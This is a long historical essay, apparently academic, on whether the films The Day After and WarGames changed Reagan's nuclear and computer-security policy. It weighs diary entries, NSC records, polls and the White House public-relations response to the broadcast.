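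Reagan wrote the sentence about propaganda privately in his diary, after more than a month to think. His public comment, which Overpeck reports, was almost the same. Two days after the broadcast, he called the film "well-handled" but said it "didn't say anything we didn't already know". Nuclear war would be horrible, he said, "which is why we're doing what we're doing". If the film had converted him and he was hiding it, one would expect his diary to differ from his public comment.

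The most likely reading of the two entries seems to be that Reagan disliked the film's politics but was still shaken by its images. The film clearly affected how he felt and kept nuclear war on his mind, but neither entry contains any sign that it changed what he believed about nuclear weapons or what he thought America should do about them. This fits Kisielius and Sternthal's account, in which a vivid message mostly brings up thoughts the viewer already has.

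In *'Can anybody hear us?'* (Brunet and Fryers, 2023), the historian Brunet thinks it would be an exaggeration to say that *The Day After* changed the course of the Cold War, but he counts it as one of many factors that encouraged Reagan to become more conciliatory. Reagan's diary does not rule this out. A gloomy morning at Camp David could have made him slightly more willing to talk to Moscow, even if he never wrote that down.

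### Stories that people tell about the film

In the most popular story, the Reagan administration sent Meyer a telegram that read, "Don't think your movie didn't have any part of this, because it did." Meyer told the Lawrence Journal-World in 2003 (*Fallout from 'The Day After'*) that it came when Reagan signed the intermediate-range treaty with Gorbachev at Reykjavik. The Reykjavik summit in October 1986 ended without an agreement, and Reagan signed the INF Treaty in Washington fourteen months later. In a 2010 interview, Meyer called the telegram a myth and said the sentiment came from a friend's letter. In his more recent essay, he leaves out the telegram but still writes that Reagan flew to Iceland to sign the treaty.

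Overpeck concludes that the film had "no immediately noticeable impact" on Reagan's foreign policy. According to his summary of the relevant pages of Reagan's 1990 memoir, *An American Life*, Reagan recalled that the film depressed him and showed him that a nuclear war could not be won. When he realised that some officers on both sides thought it could, he ordered faster research on SDI, which he saw as the best hope of preventing war. He also kept insisting that the new missiles go to Europe, because he thought they would push Moscow back to the negotiating table. Overpeck's summary differs from another version of the story, in which the memoir directly links the film to the INF Treaty.

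If Overpeck represents Reagan correctly, the decision Reagan linked to the film was to speed up SDI. At Reykjavik, a dispute over SDI stopped Reagan and Gorbachev from agreeing to abolish nuclear weapons. Even the link between the film and SDI is doubtful, because Reagan published the memoir seven years after the events, had announced SDI months before he saw the film, and had said publicly in April 1982 that a nuclear war could not be won.

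Meyer also described a screening for the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Someone he knew in the room told him that the chiefs didn't snicker or pick the film apart but "sat there like they were turned to stone". Meyer, the film's director, was repeating one unnamed witness's account twenty years later. It may well be true, but the chiefs might have been silent out of horror, out of politeness, or because they were watching a film about their own job beside colleagues. Even if the film affected them strongly, we can't infer much about the policies they would support. In December 1986, when Reagan asked the Joint Chiefs to consider eliminating all ballistic missiles within a decade, they took turns listing the drawbacks, according to minutes that Wilson describes. The group had a new chairman by then, so not all of its members were the same.

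### WarGames and the directive on computer security

In *WarGames*, a teenager breaks into the computer at NORAD, the command that watches for air and missile attacks on North America. He thinks he has found a game and nearly starts a third world war. The main source for Reagan's response to the film is Fred Kaplan's *Dark Territory*, a history of cyber war. MEL Magazine's *An Oral History of How the Movie ‘WarGames’ Inspired Ronald Reagan’s Cybersecurity* combines excerpts from the book with recollections from people who were involved.

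Reagan saw *WarGames* through a family connection. Lawrence Lasker, who wrote the film with Walter Parkes, had known the Reagans since childhood, when they came to his parents' Saturday dinner parties. Shortly before the film's release, he spotted Nancy Reagan in a motorcade on a Los Angeles freeway and signalled that he would call her. He phoned her office the next day and arranged a screening.

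The Reagans watched WarGames at Camp David on Saturday 4 June 1983, the day after it opened. Mark Weinberg, an assistant press secretary who was in the room, remembers that everyone was quiet at the end until Nancy Reagan asked, "Could that really happen?" The president's doctor said yes, he had done it himself, but he meant the scene in which the hero uses the ring from a drinks can to work a payphone.

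Four days later Reagan was at a White House meeting with officials and members of Congress. According to Kaplan, he put down his index cards and asked whether anyone had seen the film. Nobody had, so he described the plot at length while the defence experts tried not to smirk. Then he asked General John Vessey, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, whether such a thing could happen. Vessey said he would find out, and a week later he reported back: "Mr. President, the problem is much worse than you think."

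Vessey's staff had passed the question to Donald Latham, the assistant secretary of defence responsible for communications and intelligence. Latham had worked at the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications. Kaplan writes that the question set off memos, working groups and studies. These culminated on 17 September 1984 in NSDD-145, a confidential presidential directive on the security of telecommunications and computer systems. It warned that the new machines were highly vulnerable to interception and that foreign intelligence services were already exploiting this "extensively". Latham oversaw the drafting and put the NSA in charge of fixing the problem.

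Some links in this chain are better supported than others. An eyewitness confirms the screening, and Weinberg also confirms that Reagan raised the film with congressmen afterwards. The directive has a title, a number and a date. Vessey's reply and the work that followed rest mainly on Kaplan's reporting. Other worries about computers could have shaped the result over those fifteen months. But Latham, the official who answered the president's question, then took charge of the directive, so the case for a link doesn't rest on timing alone.

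It is harder to say whether the directive would have existed without *WarGames*, but some directive would probably have followed eventually as offices bought more computers. Willis Ware, a computer scientist at the RAND Corporation, had been warning the Defense Department about intrusions for years. He also advised the film's writers. When they wondered whether a teenager could plausibly get into NORAD's computers, he told them that staff often left a line open so they could work from home at weekends. Latham quickly answered Vessey's question, which suggests that specialists in the government knew about the problem too. The film probably brought an existing expert warning to the president sooner than the usual channels would have.

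Some people claim the film had a much larger effect. David Scott Lewis, a hacker who was one of the models for the hero, told MEL Magazine that Reagan's viewing led both superpowers to take systems offline and put more humans in control of their weapons. He offers no evidence for this, and the chain of events Kaplan traces leads only to computer security. While the writers were researching the film, General James Hartinger of NORAD told them that the Defense Department kept pressing him to speed things up and get humans "out of the loop". Hartinger loved the film's message that people should stay in the loop. That was the film's main point about nuclear war, but there is no record of its influence like the one for hacking.

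*WarGames* also influenced policy indirectly, through Congress rather than the president. Kevin Bankston, a lawyer who works on technology and privacy, says that legislators watched clips of it in committee hearings while considering the first federal laws against hacking in 1984. Those laws preceded the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986, still the main American statute against hacking.

Weinberg rejects the idea that films shaped Reagan's views on nuclear weapons or the Soviet Union, saying that Reagan watched them for entertainment and had formed those views long before. Weinberg is a loyal former aide who wrote a book about the film nights, so he has some reason to defend Reagan against the charge that films shaped his policy. He also grants that *WarGames* weighed on Reagan's mind and "reinforced" his commitment to getting rid of nuclear weapons. His remarks suggest that a film could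 hold Reagan's attention and prompt a question without changing his basic beliefs. Reagan's diary suggests much the same about *The Day After*.

### Why one film led to a directive

*WarGames* led Reagan to ask whether an outsider could break into a military computer. He didn't know, and the answer surprised him. *The Day After* didn't leave him with a factual question like this. He said everyone already knew that nuclear war would be horrible, and his officials had already given him an estimate of how many people would die.

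It was also clear who should answer the question about hacking. Vessey could pass it to Latham, who was responsible for the military's communications and had the expertise to answer. The film had drawn attention to the problem, but Latham's answer made it credible by giving the administration an official finding to act on. If Reagan had come back from Camp David in October and asked how to prevent the war in *The Day After*, nearly every national security department could have claimed the question as its own, and they disagreed with one another.

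The third difference is that the United States hardly had a policy on computer security in 1983, so Reagan could sign a new one without reversing anything. To change nuclear policy, a film would have had to overcome many existing commitments, including the missiles about to arrive in Europe, and Reagan's own theory of how a military build-up would lead to disarmament.

Even the computer directive met resistance when it threatened someone's interests. Jack Brooks, a Democratic congressman from Texas, objected to giving the NSA, whose job was to spy on foreigners, authority over the computers of ordinary Americans. Common Dreams describes the directive as the start of a "sweeping governmental effort", but Congress passed Brooks's bill, which removed the directive's broadest power.

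These differences also affect what evidence survives for historians. A question to a general produces memos that end up in archives. If *The Day After* made Reagan a little more patient with Soviet negotiators, or readier to accept a conciliatory draft from his speechwriters, it would not have left comparable records. Their absence is therefore weaker evidence against the influence of *The Day After* than it would be against that of *WarGames*. But without such records, Craig's argument depends on what Reagan did over the next few months, above all on the speech of January 1984, which he had several other reasons to give.

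## Whether Reagan's Soviet policy changed in the winter of 1983 to 1984

Craig credits *The Day After* with Reagan's turn to diplomacy in early 1984. The claim holds only if Reagan's policy really changed and probably would not have changed without the film. The main evidence for a change is one speech, and memos, drafts and meeting notes kept by National Security Council (NSC) staff show fairly closely how officials came to write it.

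### The reversal thesis and its main exhibit

In *The Reagan Reversal* (1997), the political scientist Beth Fischer made the best-known case that Reagan's Soviet policy changed. She compares two speeches. On 31 October 1983 Kenneth Dam, the deputy secretary of state, said that the main aim of American policy was to thwart Soviet expansion, and warned against hoping for quick breakthroughs. On 16 January 1984 Reagan gave a televised address on relations with Moscow. Fischer calls this address the turning point.

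The Hoover Institution's *Reagan's Plan* sets out the three explanations Fischer considers, then disputes her conclusion. Reagan might have softened because 1984 was an election year, or because Shultz and McFarlane had taken over from a passive president. Fischer prefers the third explanation, that Reagan led the change himself after a genuine conversion. In her account, several shocks convinced him that the superpowers could blunder into a nuclear war: the shooting down of a Korean airliner, *The Day After*, a Pentagon briefing on nuclear war and the Soviet reaction to Able Archer 83. So even the leading advocate of a reversal gives the film only part of the credit, and she thinks these shocks acted on a hatred of nuclear weapons that Reagan already had. Her dating has the clear advantage of ruling out Gorbachev as the cause of whatever had changed by the time of the speech, since he took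 power fourteen months later.

In the speech (Reagan Library, 1984), Reagan said that deterrence was essential but "not the beginning and end" of his policy. He proposed that the two governments work on reducing the use of force in international disputes, cutting their arsenals and building a better working relationship. He called reducing the risk of nuclear war his first priority, repeated his support for the zero option and said he wanted one for all nuclear arms. At the end he imagined a Soviet couple, Ivan and Anya, sheltering from the rain with an American couple, Jim and Sally, and talking about their children and jobs rather than about their governments.

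Much of the speech was less friendly. Reagan accused Moscow of breaking arms agreements, exploiting regional wars and abusing human rights. He also said that people who saw a growing danger of war were "profoundly mistaken", because American strength had made the world safer. That is an odd message for a speech supposedly prompted by his new fear of nuclear war, though a frightened president might say it to calm the public.

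### How the speech came to be written

On 16 November 1983 Reagan told Shultz and McFarlane to form a small, secret group to review relations with the Soviet Union. The group met over breakfast at the State Department three days later. According to the Reagan Library's *Saturday Group Notes*, Shultz said that the administration needed an authoritative statement of its policy and that officials had already started work on a speech. A paper handed out at the meeting listed three aims that closely match the three tasks in Reagan's January address. It proposed to pursue them through realism, strength and negotiation, and Reagan used almost the same three words in the address. This outline therefore existed a day before ABC broadcast *The Day After*, but Reagan had watched the film nearly six weeks earlier.

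Jack Matlock, the NSC's Soviet specialist, began drafting in November and expected Reagan to give the speech in December, according to the Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note*, part of the State Department's official record. He had a draft by mid-December, but the White House postponed the speech to January. The draft dated 16 December is harsher than the final text. It mentions the Soviet Union's "monstrous arsenal" and calls the attack on the airliner a "dastardly act", phrases Reagan did not use.

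In a memo of 20 December, among the papers in the Reagan Library's *Speech on US-Soviet Relations Background Material*, Matlock admitted that the speech might seem "a trifle dull" but argued that calm and consistency were the point. He allowed that livelier wording might help but warned that "vivid language is tricky", because people take it out of context and it overshadows the main message. He also wanted to cut a reference to a possible summit, since Moscow would suspect that Reagan wanted one for his re-election campaign.

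Reagan found the draft dull too. According to a memo to him from McFarlane and Michael Deaver, another senior aide, he first thought it was pedestrian, put too much into one speech and "covered no new ground". (The memo is dated 5 January 1983, evidently a typing error for 1984.) The two aides agreed with him on every point and reminded him that he had said it all before. They still thought he should give the speech, because many Americans and Europeans wrongly believed that his policies made nuclear war more likely. They predicted that the press would treat its tone as news, "even if it shouldn't be".

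This memo is hard to reconcile with a reversal, because a president who had just abandoned his old policy would be unlikely to complain that the speech announcing the new one contained nothing new. Fischer's defenders could answer that Matlock prepared the memo and that officials like to present a change as consistency. That might explain the aides' reassurances, but the complaint came from Reagan. Reagan also described a modest purpose in his diary on the evening of 16 January. He called the speech "low key" and said it was written to counter Soviet propaganda that he was insincere about peace.

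A passage on abolishing nuclear weapons, added late in the drafting, may reflect a more personal influence. It is absent from the draft of 16 December, but a draft of 5 January has Reagan supporting a zero option for all nuclear weapons. The film might have been on his mind if he asked for those lines himself, but the key sentence repeats what he had told the Japanese parliament in November, and he had been expressing the same wish since 1982.

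### The airliner and the overtures it interrupted

On 1 September 1983 a Soviet interceptor shot down Korean Air Lines flight 007, which had entered prohibited Soviet airspace on its way from New York to Seoul. Simon Miles reports in *The War Scare That Wasn't* (2020) that the head of Soviet foreign intelligence later told Erich Mielke, East Germany's security minister, that the Soviet side had been "absolutely convinced" the airliner was a spy plane. An error like that could well have made Reagan worry about accidental war, as Fischer believes, but the effect on American policy that officials recorded was a delay in diplomacy.

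At the breakfast on 19 November, Shultz reviewed what the administration had been doing before the Soviet Union shot down the airliner. In the spring he had started regular meetings with Anatoly Dobrynin, the Soviet ambassador. Reagan had talked to Dobrynin for two hours and pressed him about a group of Pentecostal Christians, whom the Soviet government later released. The two countries had negotiated a grain agreement and begun talks on consulates and exchanges. Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet foreign minister, was to visit New York and perhaps see Reagan in Washington, and Shultz might then have gone to Moscow. The shooting "derailed these plans", according to the notes. In late November Matlock was still asking when the United States should resume the bilateral talks it had suspended.

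Fischer's comparison therefore starts from a low point. The tone changed strikingly between October and January, but in January the administration was largely returning to what it had been trying to do in June. Dam's October speech was also closer to the new approach than it seems. Dam attended the breakfast and favoured looking for trade-offs with Moscow. His warning against expecting quick results was still the common view at the breakfast, where Robert Gates of the CIA called the prospects for the next twelve months "dismal".

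### The briefing on the war plan

On 18 November, Weinberger and Vessey briefed Reagan on the Single Integrated Operational Plan (SIOP), the American plan for fighting a nuclear war. In his diary, Reagan called the briefing "a most sobering experience". He added that the chiefs had been working on it since he asked for it in October 1981, so *The Day After* cannot have prompted the request. Reagan had ordered the policy review two days before the briefing, so the briefing cannot have prompted the review.

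The film could still have affected how Reagan reacted to the briefing. He had recently watched a dramatized nuclear attack on an American city, which may have made the briefing's targets and timings seem less abstract. He mentions both the film and the briefing in that day's diary entry but doesn't connect them.

### Able Archer 83 and how dangerous it was

Able Archer 83 was the last in a series of NATO exercises that autumn. In its scenario, Soviet forces invaded West Germany using chemical weapons, and NATO eventually responded with nuclear strikes. The fighting was simulated without troops, because the exercise was meant to practise the decisions and messages that would release nuclear weapons. The White House kept Reagan, Vice President George Bush and the Joint Chiefs out of the exercise to show Moscow that it was only a rehearsal.

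The Soviet military reacted more strongly than usual. Leonard Perroots, then the intelligence chief of the US Air Force in Europe, later described the reaction in a memorandum quoted in the Office of the Historian's *Appendix A Editorial Note*. On the evening of 2 November, Soviet fighter-bomber divisions in East Germany went on heightened alert, with orders to arm one squadron in each regiment and have it ready to take off within 30 minutes. If every regiment got the same order, it covered at least 108 aircraft. Perroots advised his commander that there was too little evidence to raise the real American alert level. In December he saw an NSA report that another Soviet air force had made "preparations for immediate use of nuclear weapons". He wrote that he was not sure what he would have advised if he had known this in November.

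American analysts disagreed for years about what the alert meant. Two intelligence estimates in 1984 concluded that Soviet leaders saw no real danger of imminent war and that their talk of war was mostly propaganda. In February 1990 the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, a panel of outside advisers, disputed this after reading hundreds of documents and conducting more than 75 interviews. It concluded that Soviet leaders had thought an American first strike was becoming more likely, perhaps under cover of an exercise, and that the estimates had led Reagan to underestimate the risk. The National Security Archive, a research group that spent twelve years getting the board's review declassified, quotes its warning that the United States might have put relations with Moscow "on a hair trigger" and calls the review the strongest evidence so far that the danger was real.

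Miles thinks the near miss is a myth. He used East German, Czechoslovak and other Eastern bloc archives, and found that Warsaw Pact officers knew the outline of Able Archer in advance and recognised it as an exercise. An East German spy at NATO headquarters reported no preparations for war. The Politburo, the Soviet Union's ruling committee, had held an emergency meeting the day after the airliner was shot down, but its first meeting after Able Archer dealt only with domestic business. At the next one it decided not to shoot down another foreign aircraft that strayed into Soviet airspace. Miles also points out that the alert ended on 9 November, just as the exercise moved to the use of nuclear weapons, when a government that feared a disguised attack would have stayed ready.

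He also traces most of the story to one man, Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who was secretly working for Britain. Gordievsky said that RYaN, a Soviet project to detect a surprise attack, had raised the alarm. Miles shows that in 1983 RYaN was still a research project on using computers to analyse intelligence, and that its designers did not finalise its list of 292 warning signs until 1986.

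Miles has better evidence about what the Warsaw Pact believed, since the advisory board relied mainly on Western sources. His case still has gaps. The KGB's archives remain closed, and several of his witnesses are retired Soviet officials who would not want to admit having panicked. The title of the NSA report also gives the dates 2–11 November, which may mean that one of the alerts lasted longer than he says. Soviet leaders were probably worried about American strength but not expecting an attack that week. Matlock made a similar judgment in January 1984, writing that they were not very nervous about an immediate war but were "very nervous" about the military balance in five to ten years.

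Able Archer's influence on Reagan's decisions depended less on how dangerous the exercise was than on how much he had heard about it by January. According to the Office of the Historian, American intelligence paid little attention to the Soviet response in November 1983. Some officials began pressing the matter in spring 1984, and Gordievsky's fuller account, with documents, did not begin to circulate in Washington until October 1985. Reagan's diary entry of 18 November, a week after the exercise, doesn't mention it. The exercise may have added to a general sense of tension, but Reagan could not have reacted in January to details that his analysts had not yet put together.

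### What Reagan came to think about Soviet fear

Reagan's view of Soviet fears does seem to have changed in 1983. In his diary entry for 18 November he wrote that Soviet leaders were "so paranoid about being attacked" that America should tell them it had no such intention, without being soft on them. He and Shultz had talked that day about forming a small group of experts on the Soviet Union to help set up channels to Moscow. In an interview with Richardson (2013), published as *1983*, Matlock recalled that Reagan recognised this fear only gradually. He kept asking allied leaders whether the Soviets could really be afraid of the United States, and the leaders said that perhaps they were. He then pushed his staff to arrange a summit so that he could reassure the Soviet leader in person.

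McFarlane gave a different account in December 1988, when he told an official that Reagan thought the Soviets were either strangely paranoid or pretending to be afraid, and that in both cases he should ignore it. He added that the January speech was "a natural step in a long-planned shift of policy", which neither Gordievsky's reports nor the Soviet war scare had caused. Reagan's diary is better evidence of his attitude to Soviet fear because he wrote it at the time, and in it he wants to respond to the fear. McFarlane's claim that the shift was long planned fits the records of the spring overtures.

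This new belief more likely came from Soviet complaints and conversations with allies than from *The Day After*, a drama about Americans. In *Hartman-Gromyko Meeting*, Matlock (1983) told McFarlane on 28 October about a complaint Gromyko had made to the American ambassador nine days earlier. Gromyko said that Reagan's government did not accept the Soviet system as legitimate and so would never negotiate seriously. Matlock thought the complaint was partly self-serving, but the administration did adjust what it said. The paper for the November breakfast advised against openly challenging the system's legitimacy, and the January memo said the speech should tell Soviet leaders that Reagan would deal with them "on a basis of equality".

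### A policy older than the film

Reagan had approved the speech's main subjects a year earlier. On 17 January 1983 he signed NSDD 75, a directive that set out a four-part agenda for dealing with Moscow, as the Office of the Historian's *Foreign Relations, 1981–1988, Volume IV* explains. The speech covers all four parts, which were arms control, human rights, regional conflicts and bilateral relations.

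The Hoover Institution's essay argues that Reagan had long intended to rebuild American strength first and negotiate afterwards, which would make the speech a change of tactics within one strategy. He did begin the speech with America's recovery and only then offered talks. Almost nothing could count against this theory, since hard-line statements fit the first phase and conciliatory ones fit the second. But it has some independent support. When Matlock was offered his NSC job in 1983, he was told that Reagan had felt too weak to negotiate when he took office, and that with a larger defence budget he was now eager to start. Matlock recalled this thirty years later and admired Reagan, so his memory may be generous. But McFarlane said something similar in private at the November breakfast, that three years of work had put the United States in "a position of strength".

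Reagan was also under political pressure to soften his tone. Bush told the group that the public was uneasy because it thought the administration wasn't communicating with Moscow. Edwin Meese, Reagan's counsellor, noted that many people criticised the president for his rhetoric and doubted that he was serious about negotiating. Gates expected any initiative to look like election politics and wanted to use 1984 to prepare for a second term. Reagan's officials clearly had the election in mind, but the notes don't record his own thinking about it, and Fischer rejects the election as the main explanation.

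Allied governments also wanted a change of tone. They had agreed to host the new missiles despite huge protests, and the January memo warned Reagan that many influential Europeans thought he was "too quick on the trigger". Hans-Dietrich Genscher, the West German foreign minister, reportedly danced for joy when he read the speech.

The weapons programmes did not change. The first American missiles had arrived in Europe in November, and Reagan said in the speech that he was ready to deploy the rest over five years if there was no agreement. He did not offer to limit SDI, and he kept to the zero option on intermediate-range missiles. The Soviet news agency TASS called the speech propaganda that restated a known position. TASS had reason to be dismissive, but Reagan's own aides had told him much the same. At a meeting in December 1984, according to minutes that Wilson quotes, Reagan's goal was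 still "the total elimination of nuclear weapons". But he continued to pursue SDI and new strategic forces throughout his second term.

### How much of the change could be the film's

Reagan put more effort into talking to Moscow from mid-November 1983, and he spoke more gently. If *The Day After* altered any decision, it was most likely his order of 16 November to review policy toward the Soviet Union. He gave the order about five weeks after he saw the film, and the notes don't record his reasons. If he had been dwelling on nuclear war, he might have wanted the review sooner than he otherwise would have.

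Apart from the timing, nothing in the planning papers supports the third premise of the influence argument, that the film altered a decision. The notes of the breakfast on 19 November don't mention the film, although ABC was to show it the next evening and Shultz was to appear straight afterwards. The January memo in which two close aides explained to Reagan why he should give the speech doesn't mention it either. The premise is therefore possible but weakly supported.

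The fourth premise, that the decision would otherwise have been different, looks false for the speech. If Reagan had never watched the tape, Shultz would still have wanted to revive the meetings that the downing of the airliner had interrupted, the missiles would still have reached Europe, and Reagan would still have had nervous allies and an election as reasons to sound less warlike. He would very probably have given much the same speech that winter. The film might have made him a little keener to give it or contributed to the lines about abolition, but a larger direct effect seems unlikely. It might also have had an indirect effect by adding to the public unease that Bush described the day before the broadcast.

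## The film's effect on the public and the White House campaign around it

Even if *The Day After* had little direct effect on Reagan, it could have influenced him by frightening voters, legislators or allies into demanding a different policy. For that to happen, the film had to change what the public wanted, and public pressure had to change what the administration did. There is much better evidence for the second effect than for the first.

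About 100 million people watched the broadcast, according to Overpeck. It was on in 46 percent of American homes with a television (a rating of 46) and in 62 percent of the homes watching anything at that hour (a share of 62). No television film had drawn a larger audience, and forecasts had ranged from 30 to 80 million. *Before and after the day after* (Crossen, Smith and colleagues, 1986) gives a lower figure of over 80 million, which would be about a third of the country.

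The quarrel over the film helped increase its audience, and both sides expected it to change viewers' minds. Freeze groups obtained advance copies and prepared kits for viewing parties and canvassing. One organiser told the New York Times that ABC was doing "a $7 million advertising job for our issue". Another suggested using the American flag at events so that peace campaigners would stop looking unpatriotic. On the other side, the preacher Jerry Falwell called the film "a pre-emptive strike" on deterrence, and the publisher of the conservative magazine National Review predicted "ignorant public hysteria".

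### What the surveys found

In the quickest test of the film's effect, researchers at George Washington University telephoned random samples of Americans on the evening of the broadcast, some just before the film and some just after it. Crossen and colleagues report that the film did not transform views on armaments or nuclear war. They also looked at messages to the White House, Congress, ABC, counselling services and antinuclear groups, and found no new crusade against nuclear weapons. Their one surprising finding was that people rallied behind Reagan.

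Underwood (2011), in *The Apocalypse will be Televised*, a dissertation on Cold War television, gives details of this survey and three others.

| Pollster | Sample | Result |
|---|---|---|
| George Washington University | 928 people, about half of them interviewed after the film | No major change in views on the likelihood of war, the freeze or Reagan |
| Washington Post | 1,500 people, before and after | Little or no effect on Reagan's approval rating or support for his policies |
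| Abt Associates | Random samples in Boston, Kansas City and rural Nebraska, before and after | No significant change in beliefs about the likelihood of nuclear war or the chances of surviving one |
| Qube cable network | 5,500 viewers, after only | 12 percent said they now supported arms control and 6 percent that they now supported a nuclear build-up |

Overpeck concludes from such polls that the film had little effect on opinion about the freeze. The Washington Post's headline on its own results said that freeze support had grown slightly, and the university's sample was too small to rule that out. With about 460 people in each half, chance could produce a difference of six percentage points. Large majorities already favoured a freeze in 1982, so the film could add few supporters. Many of the same people doubted that Moscow would honour a freeze, and the film could not reassure them because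 it was about Kansas, not Soviet compliance.

Overpeck cites a poll from Time magazine in which more people supported Reagan's nuclear policies after the film, and more thought nuclear war unlikely. The political scientists Stanley Feldman and Lee Sigelman found that viewers' responses depended on their education. According to Underwood's summary of their study, the best-educated viewers became very slightly more likely to think that Reagan's policies were leading towards nuclear war. Viewers with no more than a high-school education became more supportive of defence spending, a tough line on Moscow and Reagan's foreign policy.

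Worry and attention changed much more. Schofield and Pavelchak (1989), in *Fallout From The Day After*, complained that the polls were misleading because they concentrated on attitudes to government policy. In their own survey, they also asked households about feelings and intentions, two weeks before the film and again afterwards. Nuclear war was more on people's minds after the broadcast. People thought they were less likely to survive one, and fewer wanted to. They were more likely to say they would act against nuclear war, especially if they had watched the film, but less confident that anything they did would help.

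That loss of confidence is a serious weakness in a fear appeal. The freeze groups tried to counter it through their viewing parties and telephone lines, but ABC refused to carry an advertisement for one antinuclear hotline during the film or for 48 hours after it.

Schofield and Pavelchak also found many of the same changes in people who had not watched. They suggest that the publicity had affected everyone, which is plausible given how much there was. If so, non-viewers aren't a clean comparison group. Some of the gloom may also have come from the news, since missiles were arriving in Europe and the Geneva talks collapsed that month.

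Psychiatrists had warned people not to watch the film alone, but the hotlines for distressed viewers received few calls. Overpeck describes two families interviewed by a television news programme the day after the broadcast. The Levys, who supported deterrence, called the film propaganda to make Americans disarm, while the Bartons, who supported the freeze, called it a slap in the face for the complacent. Both families thought the film opposed deterrence, but neither could name a scene that supported or offended their views.

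### The advice to Edwin Meese

Kevin Hopkins, who ran the White House Office of Policy Information, saw the film on 2 November and sent a memorandum about it to Edwin Meese, Reagan's counsellor, the next day. The memorandum is in a Reagan Library folder with two drafts that Hopkins attached (Hopkins 1983, in *The Day After*). He called the film "well-done and powerful" and expected it to have a significant effect on public opinion. He urged Meese and Reagan to watch it as soon as possible if they had not already. Reagan had seen it more than three weeks earlier, but Hopkins apparently had not heard.

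Hopkins also wanted Reagan to speak on national television for five minutes immediately before the film. He thought a speech earlier in the week might attract extra viewers, whereas one just beforehand would reach those already planning to watch. In the draft address, Reagan would agree that the film was horrifying because nuclear war was horrifying. He would say that everything in it could still happen under a freeze, which would leave thousands of warheads aimed at American cities. He would also describe his arms reduction proposals and defend deterrence and missile defence.

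The second draft was an article for the Wall Street Journal, meant to steer conservative commentators away from arguments that Hopkins thought they would lose. He advised them not to:

- mock the film's weaknesses as drama;
- attack ABC for showing it;
- complain about its political bias;
- deny that nuclear war was possible;
- argue about how bad a nuclear war would be.

Under the last of these, he mentioned the astronomer Carl Sagan, who had just announced that even a small nuclear exchange could devastate the atmosphere. Hopkins wrote that disputing Sagan's findings was "only thumb-twiddling", because a full-scale war would end civilisation anyway.

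Hopkins's remark about large wars was clever, but it did not address the part of Sagan's claim that mattered most for policy, which was that a small exchange could ruin the climate. If so, even a limited nuclear war would be a disaster for the country that started it, and planners would have to reconsider how many weapons they could safely use. The remark let Hopkins acknowledge the horror of nuclear war without accepting that it had any implications for the arsenal.

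He wanted the argument to be about how to prevent nuclear war while preserving freedom. He wrote that the film had settled that a nuclear war could not be won. Conservatives could now present the film as a reason for deterrence and negotiated cuts. He ended with an alternative plot in which Reagan declares a unilateral freeze, the Soviet Union grows bolder, and the same war follows. This was a little unfair to the freeze movement, whose proposal would have bound both sides.

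### What the White House did

Senior officials met on 4 November to discuss the film. Underwood describes a plan with one stage before the broadcast and another after it. The planners expected only about twenty million viewers. They wanted officials to seem calm and sympathetic, but also wanted the public to question whether "fear-provoking entertainment" about nuclear war was good for society. This second aim came close to the attack on ABC that Hopkins had advised against. In public, David Gergen, the communications director, mostly followed Hopkins's advice. He told the New York Times that the film was powerful but left out the central question of how to prevent such a catastrophe.

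Reagan did not give the address. Shultz spoke for the administration instead, from his living room, on a special edition of ABC's *Viewpoint* that began as soon as the film ended. He called the film a "vivid, dramatic portrayal" of the fact that nuclear war was unacceptable, and said that this had been the basis of American policy for decades. He said the United States had nuclear weapons only to make sure that nobody used them, and that Reagan wanted to reduce their number. MERIP's *From the Editors* (1983), an editorial in a left-wing journal on the Middle East, said that Shultz "mumbled unconvincingly" and looked as if he had just stepped off the film's set.

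Ted Koppel then chaired a discussion among Henry Kissinger, Robert McNamara, Brent Scowcroft, the conservative writer William F. Buckley, the Holocaust survivor Elie Wiesel and Sagan. Three of the six had held senior national security posts, and none represented the freeze movement. Kissinger called the film simple-minded and objected to making policy by "scaring ourselves to death". Sagan explained nuclear winter to those in the enormous audience who were still watching, and compared the superpowers to two enemies in a room awash with gasoline, each worrying about who had more matches. According to Underwood, 68 percent of viewers in one survey found the discussion helpful. A seventeen-year-old asked how the panellists could ever agree with the Russians if they couldn't agree with each other.

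The campaign went well beyond one programme, as the historian Henry Maar describes in *A Force to be Reckoned With*, after working through the files at the Reagan Library. One staff memo listed 26 possible responses. The administration placed six opinion articles in newspapers, had its officials appear widely on radio and television, and set up a Defense Department phone line for talk shows that wanted a specialist. Private groups helped. Citizens for America, a conservative lobby, sent out talking points and organised 110 press conferences for the morning after the film. High Frontier, which promoted missile defence, offered a rival film to at least 40 television stations.

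White House operators used a script to answer calls, preserved in the Reagan Library's *Response to the Movie "The Day After"* (1983). They thanked each caller, said that nothing mattered more to the president than preventing nuclear war, and asked whether he was "on the right track" in trying to reduce nuclear weapons. About half of the 596 callers that evening said yes. This result is nearly worthless as a measure of public opinion, because the callers were self-selected and had just heard the operators present the president's position favorably. The script was still a good way to respond to worried callers.

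### Whether the campaign succeeded

Hänni (2016), in *A chance for a propaganda coup?*, argues that the administration saw the film as a chance to promote its own policies and made an unprecedented effort not to attack it in public. He says the administration worked with private conservative groups to shift the debate from the horror of nuclear war to how to prevent it, where arguments for a strong defence were more persuasive.

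The records support much of Hänni's argument. Officials from Shultz down asked how to prevent a war, and the panel spent much of its time on deterrence. But changing the subject on television may not have changed viewers' minds. The university researchers found policy views unchanged on the night of the broadcast, before the press conferences and most of the articles, which suggests that the campaign's second stage had little to undo. Most viewers had probably settled their opinions on the freeze long before, and they might have kept them even if Shultz had not appeared. The rally towards Reagan fits Hänni's argument better, though people often support a president when they feel threatened, with or without a campaign.

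The strategy also predated the film. In April 1982 Red Cavaney, a White House aide, sent a memo about the growing freeze movement to Michael Deaver, Reagan's deputy chief of staff. According to Maar, Cavaney thought the movement would be very hard to neutralise completely and advised against deriding people whose beliefs might rest on moral conviction. He proposed working through the media and friendly think tanks. Officials would accept that nuclear war was terrible but argue that American strength made it less likely. Hopkins applied much the same method to the film nineteen months later.

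### Did the freeze movement change policy?

The White House took the freeze movement seriously. National security adviser William Clark wrote in April 1982 that the freeze might be the administration's most important national security "opportunity and challenge". The next month Gergen reported that he and McFarlane were to chair a group to oppose it. Maar also found that officials worked against freeze measures on state ballots and worried that Catholic bishops would cost Reagan votes. McFarlane told Wittner that he had ordered officials to make at least four public appearances each within thirty days, in a campaign that ran from spring 1982 until about late spring 1983.

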